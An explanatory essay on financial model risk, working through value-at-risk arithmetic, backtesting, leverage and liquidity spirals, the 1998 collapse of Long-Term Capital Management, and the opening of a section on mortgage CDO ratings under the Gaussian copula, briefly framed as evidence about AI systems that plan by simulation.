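# Financial model risk: plans that passed their own tests and failed on dynamics left out of the model

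## Model risk and how a financial plan is tested

Model risk is the risk of loss from acting on a model that is wrong or used outside the conditions it fits. A financial model here means a calculation that applies statistical or economic theory to data to produce a number, such as the price of an option, the chance that a borrower defaults, or the loss that a portfolio will probably not exceed over the next day. Banks and investment funds use these numbers to decide what to buy, how much to buy, and how much to borrow for it. They test the numbers before relying on them, but the tests have limits. Finance has decades of experience with those limits, so it is a natural place to look for evidence about AI systems that would choose plans by simulating them in their own model of the world.

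The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) gives two main reasons why model risk occurs: a model may contain fundamental errors, or people may use it wrongly or misunderstand its limits. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced that document in April, keeps the point about misuse: a fundamentally sound model with accurate output can still carry high model risk. (It leaves generative and agentic AI out of its scope as too new.)

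It helps to split the errors once more, which gives three sources of model risk:

- **Wrong parameters.** The form of the model is right but the numbers in it are off, say a daily volatility of 1% where the true figure is 1.5%.
- **Wrong structure.** The form itself is mistaken. Perhaps the formula treats large gains and large losses as equally likely when they aren't, or leaves out something that moves prices.
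- **Use outside the conditions the model fits.** Someone takes a model that works on days when buyers are plentiful and applies it to a week when there are none.

The split matters because more data of the same kind will correct wrong parameters but do little for the other two. In practice the categories overlap. A correlation that was right last year and is wrong this year looks like a bad parameter, but the error could equally be in the model's structure, which treated the correlation as constant.

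### One trade, from past prices to position size

An invented fund has $2 million of its own money. Its managers want to hold $10 million of US shares in the proportions of the S&P 500 and $6 million of Japanese shares in the proportions of the Nikkei 225. The example below uses figures from Glasserman's *Value at Risk (B)* (1999), which worked through the arithmetic for these two positions with market data from 23 September 1999. Like Glasserman's example, it ignores the exchange rate.

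The managers start by estimating volatility and correlation from past prices. Volatility is the typical size of a price move. They measure it as the standard deviation of daily returns, which was 1.20% for the S&P 500 and 1.44% for the Nikkei. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from -1 to 1. For daily moves in these two indices it was -0.11, so they tended slightly to move in opposite directions. This estimate is imprecise, because a year of daily prices can only determine a correlation near zero to within about 0.12 either way, even if market conditions stay the same. For one-month moves, the same data service gave -0.05.

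The managers use these estimates to compute value-at-risk (VaR), the loss they forecast the portfolio has only a stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. A one-day 99% VaR of $100 million means a forecast 1% chance of losing more than $100 million by the next day. Losses can go well beyond VaR, and Linsmeier and Pearson (1996) remark in *Risk Measurement* that the only honest way to complete the sentence "The most we can lose is" would be "everything".

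The simplest way to compute VaR assumes that profits and losses follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. VaR is then a fixed multiple of the portfolio's standard deviation, which is 1.645 for a 5% probability and 2.326 for 1%. Glasserman (1999), in *Value at Risk (A)*, calls the assumption reasonable, if imperfect, for shares and currencies but unacceptable for options, whose returns are heavily lopsided. Historical simulation instead applies past price changes to today's portfolio, without assuming a normal distribution.

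For two assets the standard deviation of the portfolio is

σ = √(a²σ₁² + b²σ₂² + 2abρσ₁σ₂)

where a and b are the dollar positions, σ₁ and σ₂ the volatilities and ρ the correlation. Working in thousands of dollars, aσ₁ is 10,000 × 0.0119856 = 119.856, and bσ₂ is 6,000 × 0.0144326 = 86.596. Then:

- 119.856² = 14,365.5
- 86.596² = 7,498.8
- 2 × 119.856 × 86.596 × (-0.110735) = -2,298.6

The sum is 19,565.7 and its square root is 139.877, so the standard deviation is $139,877. Multiplying by 2.326 gives a one-day 99% VaR of about $325,000, or 16% of the fund's capital.

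If the two markets start to move together, with a correlation of 0.8, only the last term changes. It becomes +16,606.4, which raises the sum to 38,470.7, the standard deviation to $196,139, and the VaR to about $456,000. The VaR is 40% higher, even though the fund owns the same shares and each index is no more volatile than before.

| Correlation | Portfolio standard deviation | One-day 99% VaR | VaR as share of $2 million capital |
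|---|---|---|---|
| -0.11 | $139,877 | $325,000 | 16% |
| 0 | $147,866 | $344,000 | 17% |
| 0.5 | $179,564 | $418,000 | 21% |
| 0.8 | $196,139 | $456,000 | 23% |
| 1 | $206,451 | $480,000 | 24% |

When two assets have a correlation of 1, splitting a portfolio between them has no diversification benefit, and the portfolio's standard deviation is the weighted sum of the assets' standard deviations.

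The managers then run a backtest, which compares a model's forecasts, or a strategy's simulated profits, with past data. They compute what the VaR would have been on each day of the past year and count the exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeded the VaR forecast. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three in 250 trading days. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, puts a bank's model in a green zone for up to four exceptions, amber for five to nine, and red for ten or more. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the bank's capital requirement or may forbid it to use the model. The thresholds allow for luck, since the Basel Committee calculates that an accurate model will show exactly five exceptions in 6.7% of such samples. Suppose the fund finds three exceptions, so its model passes.

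Banks run this test on both their actual profit or loss and a hypothetical one, which they calculate by revaluing yesterday's closing positions at today's prices, ignoring any trades made since. The Basel Committee counts exceptions separately for each and uses the larger count. A further check compares the hypothetical result with the one that the risk model's own factors would produce, to catch a model that leaves out something material. If our fund's model ignored the yen, for instance, this check could expose the omission. But a fund that has not begun to trade has only hypothetical results and no live result, meaning what a plan earns or achieves when someone carries it out.

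VaR describes ordinary days, so the managers add a stress test, which calculates what the portfolio would lose in a chosen extreme scenario. They choose a 10% fall in both indices. The portfolio would lose $1.6 million, leaving $400,000 of capital. That loss is more than 11 of the portfolio's standard deviations, and under the bell curve it would essentially never happen. The scenario therefore has to come from history or somebody's judgement, and it has no probability attached. The fund would barely survive, and the managers have to decide for themselves how seriously to take the scenario.

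The managers then set the size of the portfolio, using the fact that VaR under this method is proportional to the positions. If their limit is a one-day VaR of $350,000, they can hold up to about $17.2 million, so a $16 million portfolio is within the limit. With a correlation of 0.8, they could have held only about $12.3 million under the same limit, so the correlation estimate in effect determines how much the fund borrows.

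### Borrowing: leverage, margin and liquidity

The fund has $2 million of capital and borrows $14 million to hold $16 million of shares. Its leverage, the ratio of total assets to the owner's capital, is 8 to 1. A 1% fall in the shares costs 8% of the capital, and a 12.5% fall wipes it out. At 25 to 1, a 4% fall is enough to wipe it out. Leverage multiplies losses in this way, and the Financial Stability Board's *Leverage in Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (2025) describes leverage at investment funds and other nonbanks as a potentially important amplifier of stress.

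The lender holds the shares as security and lends less than they are worth. The fund must cover the rest of the price, called the margin, which is 12.5% here. Suppose both indices fall 2% in a day. The fund loses $320,000, which is slightly less than its VaR, so the day does not count as an exception. Its shares are now worth $15.68 million and its capital is $1.68 million, but 12.5% of $15.68 million is $1.96 million. The lender therefore makes a margin call, asking for the missing $280,000. If the fund has no spare cash, it must sell $2.24 million of shares, seven times its loss, and repay that much of the loan.

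The VaR calculation leaves this out. Linsmeier and Pearson note that it assumes, sometimes only implicitly, that the portfolio stays unchanged throughout the holding period. For longer periods, they give the usual rule of multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of the number of days. For our fund, the ten-day figure is about $1.03 million, over half its capital, assuming the fund keeps the same positions for all ten days while its lender monitors it.

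Whether the fund can keep its shares depends on liquidity. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* connects two meanings of the word in one model. Funding liquidity is how easily a trader can borrow money and keep the loan. If a nervous lender raises the margin from 12.5% to 20%, the fund's original $2 million supports only $10 million of shares, and the fund must sell $6 million worth even if no price has moved.

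Market liquidity is how easily someone can sell an asset without lowering its price. Shares in large American and Japanese companies are among the most liquid assets, and a $6 million sale would barely change their price. If the fund instead held the same $16 million in a thinly traded bond, selling $6 million of it might lower the price by 1%. The remaining $10 million would then lose $100,000, and at a 20% margin the fund would be short again by at least $80,000. It would have to sell more, and this loop of losses, sales and lower prices is called a liquidity spiral.

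### What the tests establish

Apart from the stress scenario, every check the managers made before they borrowed used the same price history and the same formula. Internal validation means testing a plan against the model, data or assumptions its makers used to produce it. Bank supervisors are right to care about independent reviewers, but an outsider who receives the same price history and accepts the same formula is still validating internally, because "internal" refers to the material used in the test rather than the people who run it.

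This shows that the managers did the sums correctly, that the position respects the model's limit, and that the model is consistent with the data they sampled. If the backtest had found fifteen exceptions, they would have learned that the model was bad before risking money on it. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance asked for somewhat more. It described back-testing as a comparison with outcomes from a period that the developers had not used to build the model, which guards against a model that fits only the data it was built on. But the held-back months usually come from the same market under similar conditions.

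So conditions absent from the data remain untested. The same guidance warned that estimates of risk can become overly optimistic in good times, because the available data may not reflect stress. Comparing several models doesn't solve this problem. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2016) found in *Model risk of risk models* that rival risk models give similar readings in calm periods and disagree much more when markets are in distress. (They use "model risk" to mean this disagreement, a narrower sense than the one used here.) Agreement among models in a calm year is therefore weak evidence that any of them will be reliable in a market crisis. A stress test can include conditions absent from the data, since anyone can enter a correlation of 0.8. But it tests only the conditions someone thinks to include, and if it assumes the fund can sell at the quoted price, it leaves that assumption of the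 plan untested.

Testing a plan on past prices also leaves out the plan's own effect on the market. Those prices come from a market in which the fund was not trading, so they cannot show how its orders would have moved them. This effect hardly matters for $16 million of index shares, but it may matter more than anything in the VaR formula for a fund that holds a large part of a small market.

The price history also doesn't contain other people's reactions to the plan. The lender may raise the margin. Other funds may have drawn the same conclusion from the same data and bought the same assets, which makes the position a crowded trade, where one fund's selling causes losses for the rest. Economists call risk that arises from such reactions endogenous, as opposed to shocks from outside. The usual example is the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which nearly collapsed in 1998.

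None of this implies that a plan that passes its tests will fail. The Federal Reserve's current guidance acknowledges that even after rigorous validation "material model risk can remain", which is surely true but doesn't specify how much. Case histories can show step by step how a failure happens, but people write them about firms that failed, so they can't show how often tested plans fail. Only records of many forecasts and comparisons between firms can show that.

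## The case of Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a private investment fund for institutions and wealthy people that can borrow as much as its lenders will allow. It was led by John Meriwether, who had run the bond-trading group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers where most of the senior staff had worked. His partners included Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. The fund began trading in February 1994, earned its investors more than 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and by August 1997 held $126 billion of assets on $6.7 billion of its own capital. It lost almost 90% of its capital between January and September 1998, according to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The partners had tested their portfolio with some care and added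 safety margins to the results.

Most of what outsiders know about those tests comes from Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who interviewed the partners and published the figures in a book chapter, *Arbitrage* (2006). His companion chapter, *How a Superportfolio Emerges* (2015), lists his sources as interviews with people at the fund, interviews with traders unconnected to it, published accounts (only one of which he found both detailed and consistently reliable), and price data. He used the outside traders partly to check for "exculpatory" bias in what the insiders told him. This is a good check on claims about the market, which rivals could also see, but a weak one on claims about the inside of the fund, such as which correlation went into its risk model, for which we mostly have the partners' word.

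### A convergence trade

LTCM typically bet that two closely related prices had drifted apart and would come back together. Many of these trades used swaps. In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments on a sum that never changes hands. One pays a fixed rate and the other pays a floating rate, which follows short-term interest rates. The swap spread is the fixed rate minus the yield on a government bond of the same maturity. LTCM's partners estimated that the dollar swap spread was normally about 30 basis points (0.30 percentage points).

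Suppose a ten-year US government bond yields 6.00% and the fixed rate on a ten-year swap is 6.50%. A trader who expects this 50-point spread to narrow takes two positions:

- She enters a swap on $5 billion, in which she receives 6.50% and pays the floating rate.
- She borrows $5 billion of the government bonds and sells them, which traders call short selling. She has to pay the bonds' 6.00% to their owner and buy them back later, but meanwhile she earns a short-term rate on the cash.

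The floating payments roughly cancel, so she collects less than half a percentage point a year while she waits. If all interest rates rise by one percentage point, she loses roughly 7% of $5 billion on the swap and gains about the same on the bonds. She is still exposed to changes in the spread, at about $3.5 million per basis point. If the spread returned from 50 basis points to 30, she would earn $70 million. If it widened by 15, a typical move over a year in LTCM's risk model, she would lose about $52 million.

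These are small amounts on a $5 billion position, so the trade is only worth doing with borrowed money. MacKenzie describes a real $5 billion LTCM swap-spread position that used $100–125 million of the fund's own capital. About $50 million of that was margin (a "haircut"), and the rest was a provision for adverse price moves. Unlike the position in the example, this one gained when the spread widened. It made $35 million in eight months or less, which is 0.7% of the position but 28–35% of the capital.

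Such a trade is attractive because the trader seems to need only to wait. If she holds both halves until they expire, she collects the difference she locked in at the start, even if the spread widens in the meantime. But she has to be able to hold them until then, and a paper loss of $52 million would already be about half of the capital that LTCM put behind a trade of this size.

Some of the other trades had no such guarantee even on paper. Royal Dutch and Shell shared one oil business and split its net income 60:40, yet in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost around 8% more than that split implied. LTCM short-sold Royal Dutch and bought Shell, expecting a change in British tax law to shrink the gap. If the gap had stayed the same, the fund would have lost money on the trade, because the financing cost more than the dividends brought in. The fund also sold five-year options on stock indices, because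 buyers were paying prices that implied volatility of 20% or more a year, while the S&P 500's actual volatility had been between 10% and 13% for several years. *The Sociology of Arbitrage*, Hardie's published reply to MacKenzie, argues that much of what people call arbitrage resembles most other investing. That seems right for these two trades, which relied on forecasts that no contract guaranteed.

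### How the partners tested the portfolio

The fund measured its risk with value-at-risk (VaR), as the big banks did. For a portfolio of many positions, VaR depends less on the volatility of any single position than on the correlations between them. LTCM's positions had little in common economically. There was no obvious reason for the price of Shell shares to move with the shape of the Japanese yield curve or the success of an American merger. In five years of data, the correlations were typically 0.1 or lower. The partners knew that they and other traders would create some correlation by holding all these positions at once.

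Long-Term Capital Management used more pessimistic numbers in its model than it had observed. The dollar swap spread had varied by about 12 basis points a year, and the model assumed 15. Meriwether told MacKenzie that the fund ran its analyses with correlations of around 0.3. The model predicted annual volatility of 14.5% in the fund's capital, but the actual figure was 11%. The fund had warned investors to expect 20%.

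That last comparison is better evidence than a backtest. The invented fund in the previous section had only hypothetical results, whereas LTCM had been trading with real money, and its live results were steadier than its model predicted. Those results also covered a period of market turmoil, because LTCM started during the bond-market losses of 1994, which bankrupted Orange County, California.

To see how much safety the higher correlation bought, take 20 positions of equal size and equal volatility σ, with the same correlation ρ between every pair. The volatility of the whole is

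σ × √((1 + 19ρ)/20)

| Correlation | Portfolio volatility, as a share of σ | Compared with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 0.66 times |
| 0.3 | 58% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 1.46 times |
| 1 | 100% | 1.73 times |

Raising the correlation between positions from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the estimated risk by about half. The increase for the fund was smaller, about a third (from 11% to 14.5%), perhaps because its positions were far from equal.

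The partners also ran stress tests to work out what the portfolio would lose in a stock-market crash, a default by Italy, a Chinese devaluation, or a failure of European monetary union. They bought what amounted to insurance against the Italian default and balanced the portfolio to limit the damage from a failed monetary union. They set money aside in case lenders suddenly demanded larger margins. They also required investors to leave their money in the fund for at least three years, because they knew spreads could widen before narrowing.

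Eric Rosenfeld, another partner, told MacKenzie that people at the fund expected other arbitrageurs to step in if spreads widened and limit the widening. Raising a correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 doesn't test that assumption, which is about how other traders would act after losing money themselves. Five years of mostly good results for this kind of trading contained little evidence about that.

### From the returned capital to the rescue

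The fullest official account is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report to Congress by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators. At the end of 1997, LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors, which cut its capital by 36% to $4.8 billion, but it apparently kept its positions as large as before. On assets of $129 billion, this raised its leverage from about 17 to 1 to about 27 to 1 (the report gives 28) and made each dollar of remaining capital about 1.6 times as volatile.

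LTCM's trouble began in the summer of 1998, when Salomon Brothers' new owner announced on 7 July that it was closing the bank's US arbitrage desk, which had lost about $200 million that year. Costas Kaplanis, a senior Salomon trader who had advised against a quick sale, told MacKenzie that the bank handed the positions to a different desk, which sold them quickly because it didn't have to answer for the resulting losses. Prices moved against every fund that held the same positions. By the end of July, LTCM's capital was $4.1 billion, down about 15% since January.

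On 17 August Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on its rouble debt. LTCM had little money in Russia, but banks and funds that did had to sell other assets to cover their losses. Investors everywhere then moved into the assets that were safest and easiest to sell, a shift known as a flight to quality. In most of its trades LTCM owned the less popular asset of a pair and had short-sold the more popular one, so it lost money when the prices moved apart. On 21 August alone it lost $550 million, as American and British swap spreads jumped and a merger it had bet on fell through. Over the whole month it lost $1.8 billion, which left it with $2.3 billion in capital.

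The fund could still pay its bills. It had around $4 billion of working capital, including a largely unused credit line, and needed only $2.1 billion to finance its positions. On 2 September Meriwether sent his investors a fax that reported the losses and asked for more money, arguing reasonably that wide spreads made the trades more attractive than ever. Merton recalled that the fax was on the internet within five minutes. Other traders now expected LTCM to be forced to sell, and they stopped buying what they thought it owned. LTCM held a few hurricane bonds, which let insurers pass on the risk of storm damage. The price of these bonds fell by 20% that same day, although the risk of hurricanes had not changed.

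The fund's counterparties, the firms on the other side of its trades, then demanded more collateral. The contracts required each side to hand over collateral as prices moved against it. So few trades took place in September that a wide range of prices was defensible, and the counterparties chose the ones worst for LTCM. Rosenfeld estimated that this cost the fund around $1 billion on index options alone, nearly half of its September losses. A banker who had bought options from LTCM confirmed the practice to the journalist Nicholas Dunbar, saying that his bank valued them at the highest volatility it could, to get collateral before a default.

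On 23 September, in talks at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to put $3.6 billion into the fund in return for 90% of it. The previous owners kept the other 10%, worth about $400 million. The government contributed no money. The firms agreed because a default looked worse. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest counterparties would lose between $3 billion and $5 billion if it failed.

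### How far outside the model August was

In August the fund lost 44% of its capital. An annual volatility of 14.5% is 14.5%/√12, or about 4.2%, a month, so the loss was about 10.5 of the model's monthly standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a loss that large has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁶ in any month. In the London Review of Books in 2000, MacKenzie made the same point from Dunbar's description of the model, writing that such a loss was unlikely to happen even once in the lifetime of the universe. The probability is too small for bad luck within the model to explain the loss, though it shouldn't be taken literally. The partners knew that the statistical model left out catastrophes, which is why they had stress tests.

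Correlations between the fund's positions rose, which is the usual explanation for the loss, but the rise alone doesn't come close to accounting for it. Richard Leahy, one of the partners, told MacKenzie that the correlations jumped to around 0.7. This is one person's figure, but if it is right, the increase from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies the volatility of 20 equal positions by 1.46. Monthly volatility becomes 6.1%, and the August loss is still more than seven standard deviations. Even with a correlation of 1, it would be about six.

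The individual positions must also have moved much further than the model assumed. The American swap spread averaged 41 basis points in June and July and 64 in September. An annual volatility of 15 points implies a typical move of about 7 over the two and a half months between the midpoints of those periods, but the spread moved by 23. If every position was three times as volatile as the model assumed and the correlations were 0.7, the monthly standard deviation would be about 18%, and a 44% loss would be 2.4 standard deviations, which is a bad month but a conceivable one. The 14.5% figure may also apply to the fund before it gave back the $2.7 billion, in which case the same positions, held on less capital, were from the start riskier than the figure suggests.

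The losses were concentrated. Index options and swap spreads together produced about two-thirds of them.

### Recklessness, models and leverage

MacKenzie rejects early popular accounts that blamed greed and gambling, and notes that it's hard to find anyone, inside or outside the fund, who can be shown to have called it reckless before the crisis. *Long-Term Capital Management (A), Rise and Fall* (Hoyt and Neale, 2001) reports that the partners lost all the money they had invested in the fund and that some went into personal debt. This is good evidence that they believed in what they were doing, but weaker evidence that their belief was justified. The President's Working Group points out that the managers earned more per dollar of capital the more they borrowed, and people with that incentive can sincerely underestimate a risk.

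The interviews also don't fit the charge that LTCM's traders had blind faith in mathematical models. The traders had written many of the models themselves and used their judgement to raise the numbers in the most important one. Anyone could see several of the price gaps they traded, such as the one between Royal Dutch and Shell, in a newspaper. Meriwether considered mathematics helpful but thought it mattered more to know from experience how the bond market worked and who held which bonds and why.

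But people can distrust a model and still be wrong in the same way as the model. The President's Working Group concluded that LTCM's models underestimated both the risk of its positions and the effect of those positions on the market. It did not know how large a margin of error the partners had allowed, which is the gap that MacKenzie's interviews fill. The margin was real, and it applied to the size of quantities that were already in the model. Nothing in the model represented the fund's own weight in the market, although it held more than 5% of all outstanding contracts in a number of futures markets, and well over 10% in a few. (The economist Philippe Jorion adds that a fund which uses the same volatilities and correlations to choose its positions and to measure their risk will tend to choose positions whose risk it underestimates.)

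The official inquiries put most of the weight on leverage. MacKenzie finds this almost true by definition. He compares it to explaining a plane crash by the fact that the plane had left the ground, and points out that investment banks borrowed as heavily:

| Firm | Leverage |
|---|---|
| LTCM | 28 to 1 |
| Goldman Sachs | 34 to 1 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30 to 1 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28 to 1 |
| Morgan Stanley Dean Witter | 22 to 1 |

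The figures come from GAO, which also reports the US securities regulator's reply that the banks' assets were less volatile. The banks also had other sources of income and more places to borrow.

I think MacKenzie's comparison understates the role of leverage, given the fund's decision to return $2.7 billion to investors. The fund lost roughly $4.4 billion from January to September. If it had kept the $2.7 billion and made the same losses, it would have ended September with about $3 billion. It would probably have lost less, since much of the September damage came from other firms' belief that it was about to fail. Leverage explains why the fund couldn't wait for trades that might have recovered, though it doesn't explain why spreads widened.

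LTCM's lenders and counterparties were supposed to restrain it, but GAO found that they had failed to enforce their own standards, partly because they relied on the partners' reputations and partly because they were competing for the fund's business. Some had agreed to zero initial margin. LTCM told them that its risk was similar to that of holding the S&P 500 without borrowing, and the President's Working Group thought that they either accepted this or had models that produced similar results. If they used their own models, they probably repeated LTCM's internal validation, with the same recent prices and the same kind of formula.

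### Flight to quality or imitation

According to the President's Working Group, LTCM's seemingly unrelated positions fell together because they generally relied on one bet, that the extra return on risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink. LTCM had spread its money across countries and markets, but when investors everywhere wanted safety, the bet lost everywhere. On this account, a careful person could have seen the danger by checking what the portfolio's trades had in common.

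MacKenzie accepts that the flight to quality happened but thinks that imitation of LTCM also contributed to the fund's losses. Some traders had worked out its trades from their own dealings with it, some had heard rumours, and many had looked for the same kind of opportunity because their bosses wanted the same profits. By 1998 many banks and hedge funds held parts of the same crowded trade, which he calls a "superportfolio". A loss in one part made them sell others, which spread losses between markets that had no economic connection. If this is right, judging LTCM's risk would have required knowing what everyone else held and what would make them sell, as well as what was in LTCM's own portfolio.

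The interviews give several reasons why they sold. A large British bank with no tradition of risk-taking closed its swap-spread positions because its managers disliked the volatility. Hedge funds without LTCM's three-year restriction on withdrawals expected their investors to leave after losing about 15%. Some banks gave each trading desk a VaR limit, and a desk that reached its limit had to sell whether or not the price was sensible. VaR therefore contributed to the price falls it was supposed to measure. Economists have since built general models of this feedback loop.

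MacKenzie tests his explanation against prices, such as swap spreads, on which a flight to quality and a sell-off by LTCM's imitators should have had different effects. A flight to quality should widen swap spreads everywhere, because swaps are harder to sell than government bonds and depend on banks staying solvent. If LTCM and its imitators were closing their positions, spreads should widen most where they had bet on narrowing, and less where they had bet on widening.

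| Country | LTCM's bet on the swap spread | June–July 1998 average | September 1998 average | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Narrowing | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | Narrowing | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| France | Widening | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| Japan | Neutral overall | 34 | 41 | 7 |

The spreads, given in basis points, follow the pattern expected from imitation. Index options show a similar pattern. LTCM had sold long-dated options on the main American, British, French, Swiss and German indices, and the volatility implied by their prices rose by between 7.1 and 9.5 percentage points. The rise was 4.7 points for the Japanese index, on which LTCM had sold none. MacKenzie has usable data on nine of the fund's thirteen major positions. All nine are consistent with imitation, and five of them contradict a pure flight to quality.

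This is fairly good evidence, but it has some problems. The prices come from JWM Partners, the firm that Meriwether founded later. The contrast between countries is weaker in proportional terms, since the French spread started low and rose by 35%, against 56% for the American one. A more serious problem, which MacKenzie acknowledges, is that a run on LTCM itself would leave the same pattern as a sell-off by its imitators. The option prices are especially hard to interpret, because in September LTCM's counterparties had a reason to quote high volatilities on the options it had sold. The prices show that what LTCM held fell by more than similar assets it didn't hold, but not how much of that was due to copying and how much to traders who sensed that LTCM was failing.

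The partners' explanations are closer to MacKenzie's than to the regulators'. Meriwether said that the "nature of the world had changed" without their recognizing it, and that he would have understood September better if he had lived through the Depression. Scholes thought their error might have been failing to realize how global the world was becoming. The partners said this after the event and had reputations to protect, and blaming a changed world was more comfortable than admitting they had been making one bet. But the outside traders support the part about imitation, and Kaplanis had no obvious reason to make excuses for LTCM.

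The case of Long-Term Capital Management is a counterexample to the claim that cautious parameters, stress tests and a good live record are together enough to make a plan safe. It can also establish the order of some events, such as that Salomon's sales began before Russia defaulted. It is much weaker evidence of how much each cause contributed to the failure, because the borrowing, the flight to quality, the copying and the run all operated within the same few weeks, and nobody can rerun those weeks without one of them.

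The attacks on New York and Washington in September 2001 set off another flight to quality, the closest thing to a repeat of 1998. JWM Partners held positions broadly similar to LTCM's, and its return that month was about zero. MacKenzie takes this as support for his view, since his interviewees thought the total capital in such trades was by then perhaps a tenth of what it had been. But JWM also borrowed less than LTCM had, so the comparison fits the leverage explanation just as well.

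### What happened to the trades

The fourteen firms had sold off LTCM's portfolio by December 1999 and, according to MacKenzie's article in the London Review of Books, made a profit. Many of the positions therefore can't have been badly mispriced when LTCM lost them, although the new owners had advantages. They had $3.6 billion of fresh capital, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates in autumn 1998. Some of them were also counterparties whose demands for collateral had drained the fund, and they had good reason to stop making those demands once they owned it.

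Spreads were generally still wide in November 1999, partly because the big American investment banks had almost entirely given up this kind of trading, which left few buyers to narrow them. The expectation that other traders would step in was therefore wrong for much longer than a few weeks. Meriwether nevertheless raised $250 million by the end of 1999 for a new fund to make similar but smaller trades, using a risk model that took account of August 1998.

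The Royal Dutch and Shell trade eventually turned out much as LTCM's partners had predicted. The premium on Royal Dutch shares, about 8% in 1997, rose above 17% at times during the crisis. It disappeared in the spring of 2001, about two and a half years after the partners lost control of the fund.

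## The case of mortgage securities and default correlation, 2007–2008

A mortgage-backed security pays its owners out of the monthly payments on a large pool of home loans. In 2006 about 22% of new American mortgages were subprime, meaning that the borrowers did not meet the credit standards of the government-sponsored agencies that buy ordinary mortgages. Wall Street banks and others packaged many of these loans into securities, then repackaged many of those securities into new ones. The rating agencies Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch typically gave 70–85% of each deal their highest rating, AAA. In 2007 and 2008 they lowered thousands of those ratings.

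LTCM's partners built their own model and invested their own money using it. Most buyers of mortgage securities relied instead on a rating that an agency calculated and the seller paid for. This makes the mortgage case harder to interpret, because a bad rating could come from a bad model or from someone's wish for a high rating.

### Tranches

The issuer of a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools debts and sells claims on the pool, called tranches, which bear its losses in a fixed order. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) gives an example with two bonds, each of which pays $1 or nothing and has a 10% chance of default. The issuer sells two tranches. The junior tranche takes the first $1 of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both do.

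If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, chance of failing, and the junior tranche has a 19% chance. The expected loss on the whole pool is still 20 cents, but half the money is now in a claim one-tenth as likely to fail as either bond. If the two bonds always default together, the senior tranche has the same 10% chance of failing as the bonds, so tranching has not made it any safer.

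High ratings made securities more attractive to investors and banks. Fitch put the chance of default within ten years at 0.19% for an AAA corporate bond and 7.26% for one rated BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Many investment managers could not buy anything below investment grade, and international rules let banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones. Around 60% of the world's structured products were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues.

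### The one-factor Gaussian copula

To rate a tranche, an agency needs to know how likely it is that many loans will default together. The standard tool was the Gaussian copula. A copula is a function that joins separate probabilities into a joint one, and "Gaussian" means that it uses the normal distribution. In the one-factor version, each loan i has a score:

√ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·Zᵢ

M is a random number that all the loans share, usually interpreted as the state of the economy. Zᵢ is a random number specific to borrower i. M and the Zᵢ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The loan defaults if its score falls below the threshold Φ⁻¹(p), where p is its probability of default and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the bell curve. For p = 5% the threshold is -1.645. The square roots keep the variance of the score at 1, so each loan's probability of default stays at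 p whatever the value of ρ. ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two loans, and it affects only how likely they are to default together.

Once M is fixed, the loans default independently of each other, and in a very large pool the share that defaults is

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M)/√(1−ρ))

Suppose M is -2. Under the model, the economy is that bad or worse about one time in 44. In that state, 14% of the loans default if ρ is 0.1, and 26% default if ρ is 0.3.

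To find the chance that more than 30% default, set the expression equal to 30% and solve for M. With ρ = 0.1 the answer is -3.63, and a standard normal variable falls below that about once in 7,000 times. With ρ = 0.3 it is only -2.20, which happens about once in 70 times. The same calculation for other inputs gives the following chances that more than 30% of the pool defaults:

| Correlation ρ | Default probability 5% | Default probability 10% |
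|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 150 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 29 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 16 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 10 |

If lenders recover half of each defaulted loan, these are also the chances that a tranche protected against the first 15% of losses will lose anything. An analyst who assumes a default probability of 5% and a correlation of 0.1, when the true values are 10% and 0.3, underestimates the chance of a loss by a factor of more than 400.

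Higher correlation also makes very low default rates more common. With p = 5%, the chance that fewer than 1% of the loans default is 4% when ρ is 0.1 and 29% when ρ is 0.3. So a strongly correlated pool will often have hardly any defaults, which makes its risk easy to underestimate.

### CDOs made from tranches of other CDOs

Mortgage securities were already divided into tranches. Issuers bought the middle ("mezzanine") tranches, often rated BBB, pooled them, and divided the pool into new tranches, most of which received AAA ratings. Traders called the product an ABS CDO (ABS stands for "asset-backed security"), in effect a CDO of CDO tranches.

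Coval and colleagues simulated what this second round does to errors. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default over five years, and assumed that investors would recover half of any bond that defaulted. Each pool had a junior tranche that took the first 6% of losses, a middle tranche that took the next 6%, and a senior tranche that took the rest. They then put the 40 middle tranches into a second CDO and divided it at the same points. Finally, they raised the default probability and rated everything again:

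| Bonds' default probability | First CDO, middle | First CDO, senior | Second CDO, middle | Second CDO, senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | BBB- | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | B+ | AAA | BBB- | AAA |
| 10% | CCC | A+ | Below the scale | AAA |
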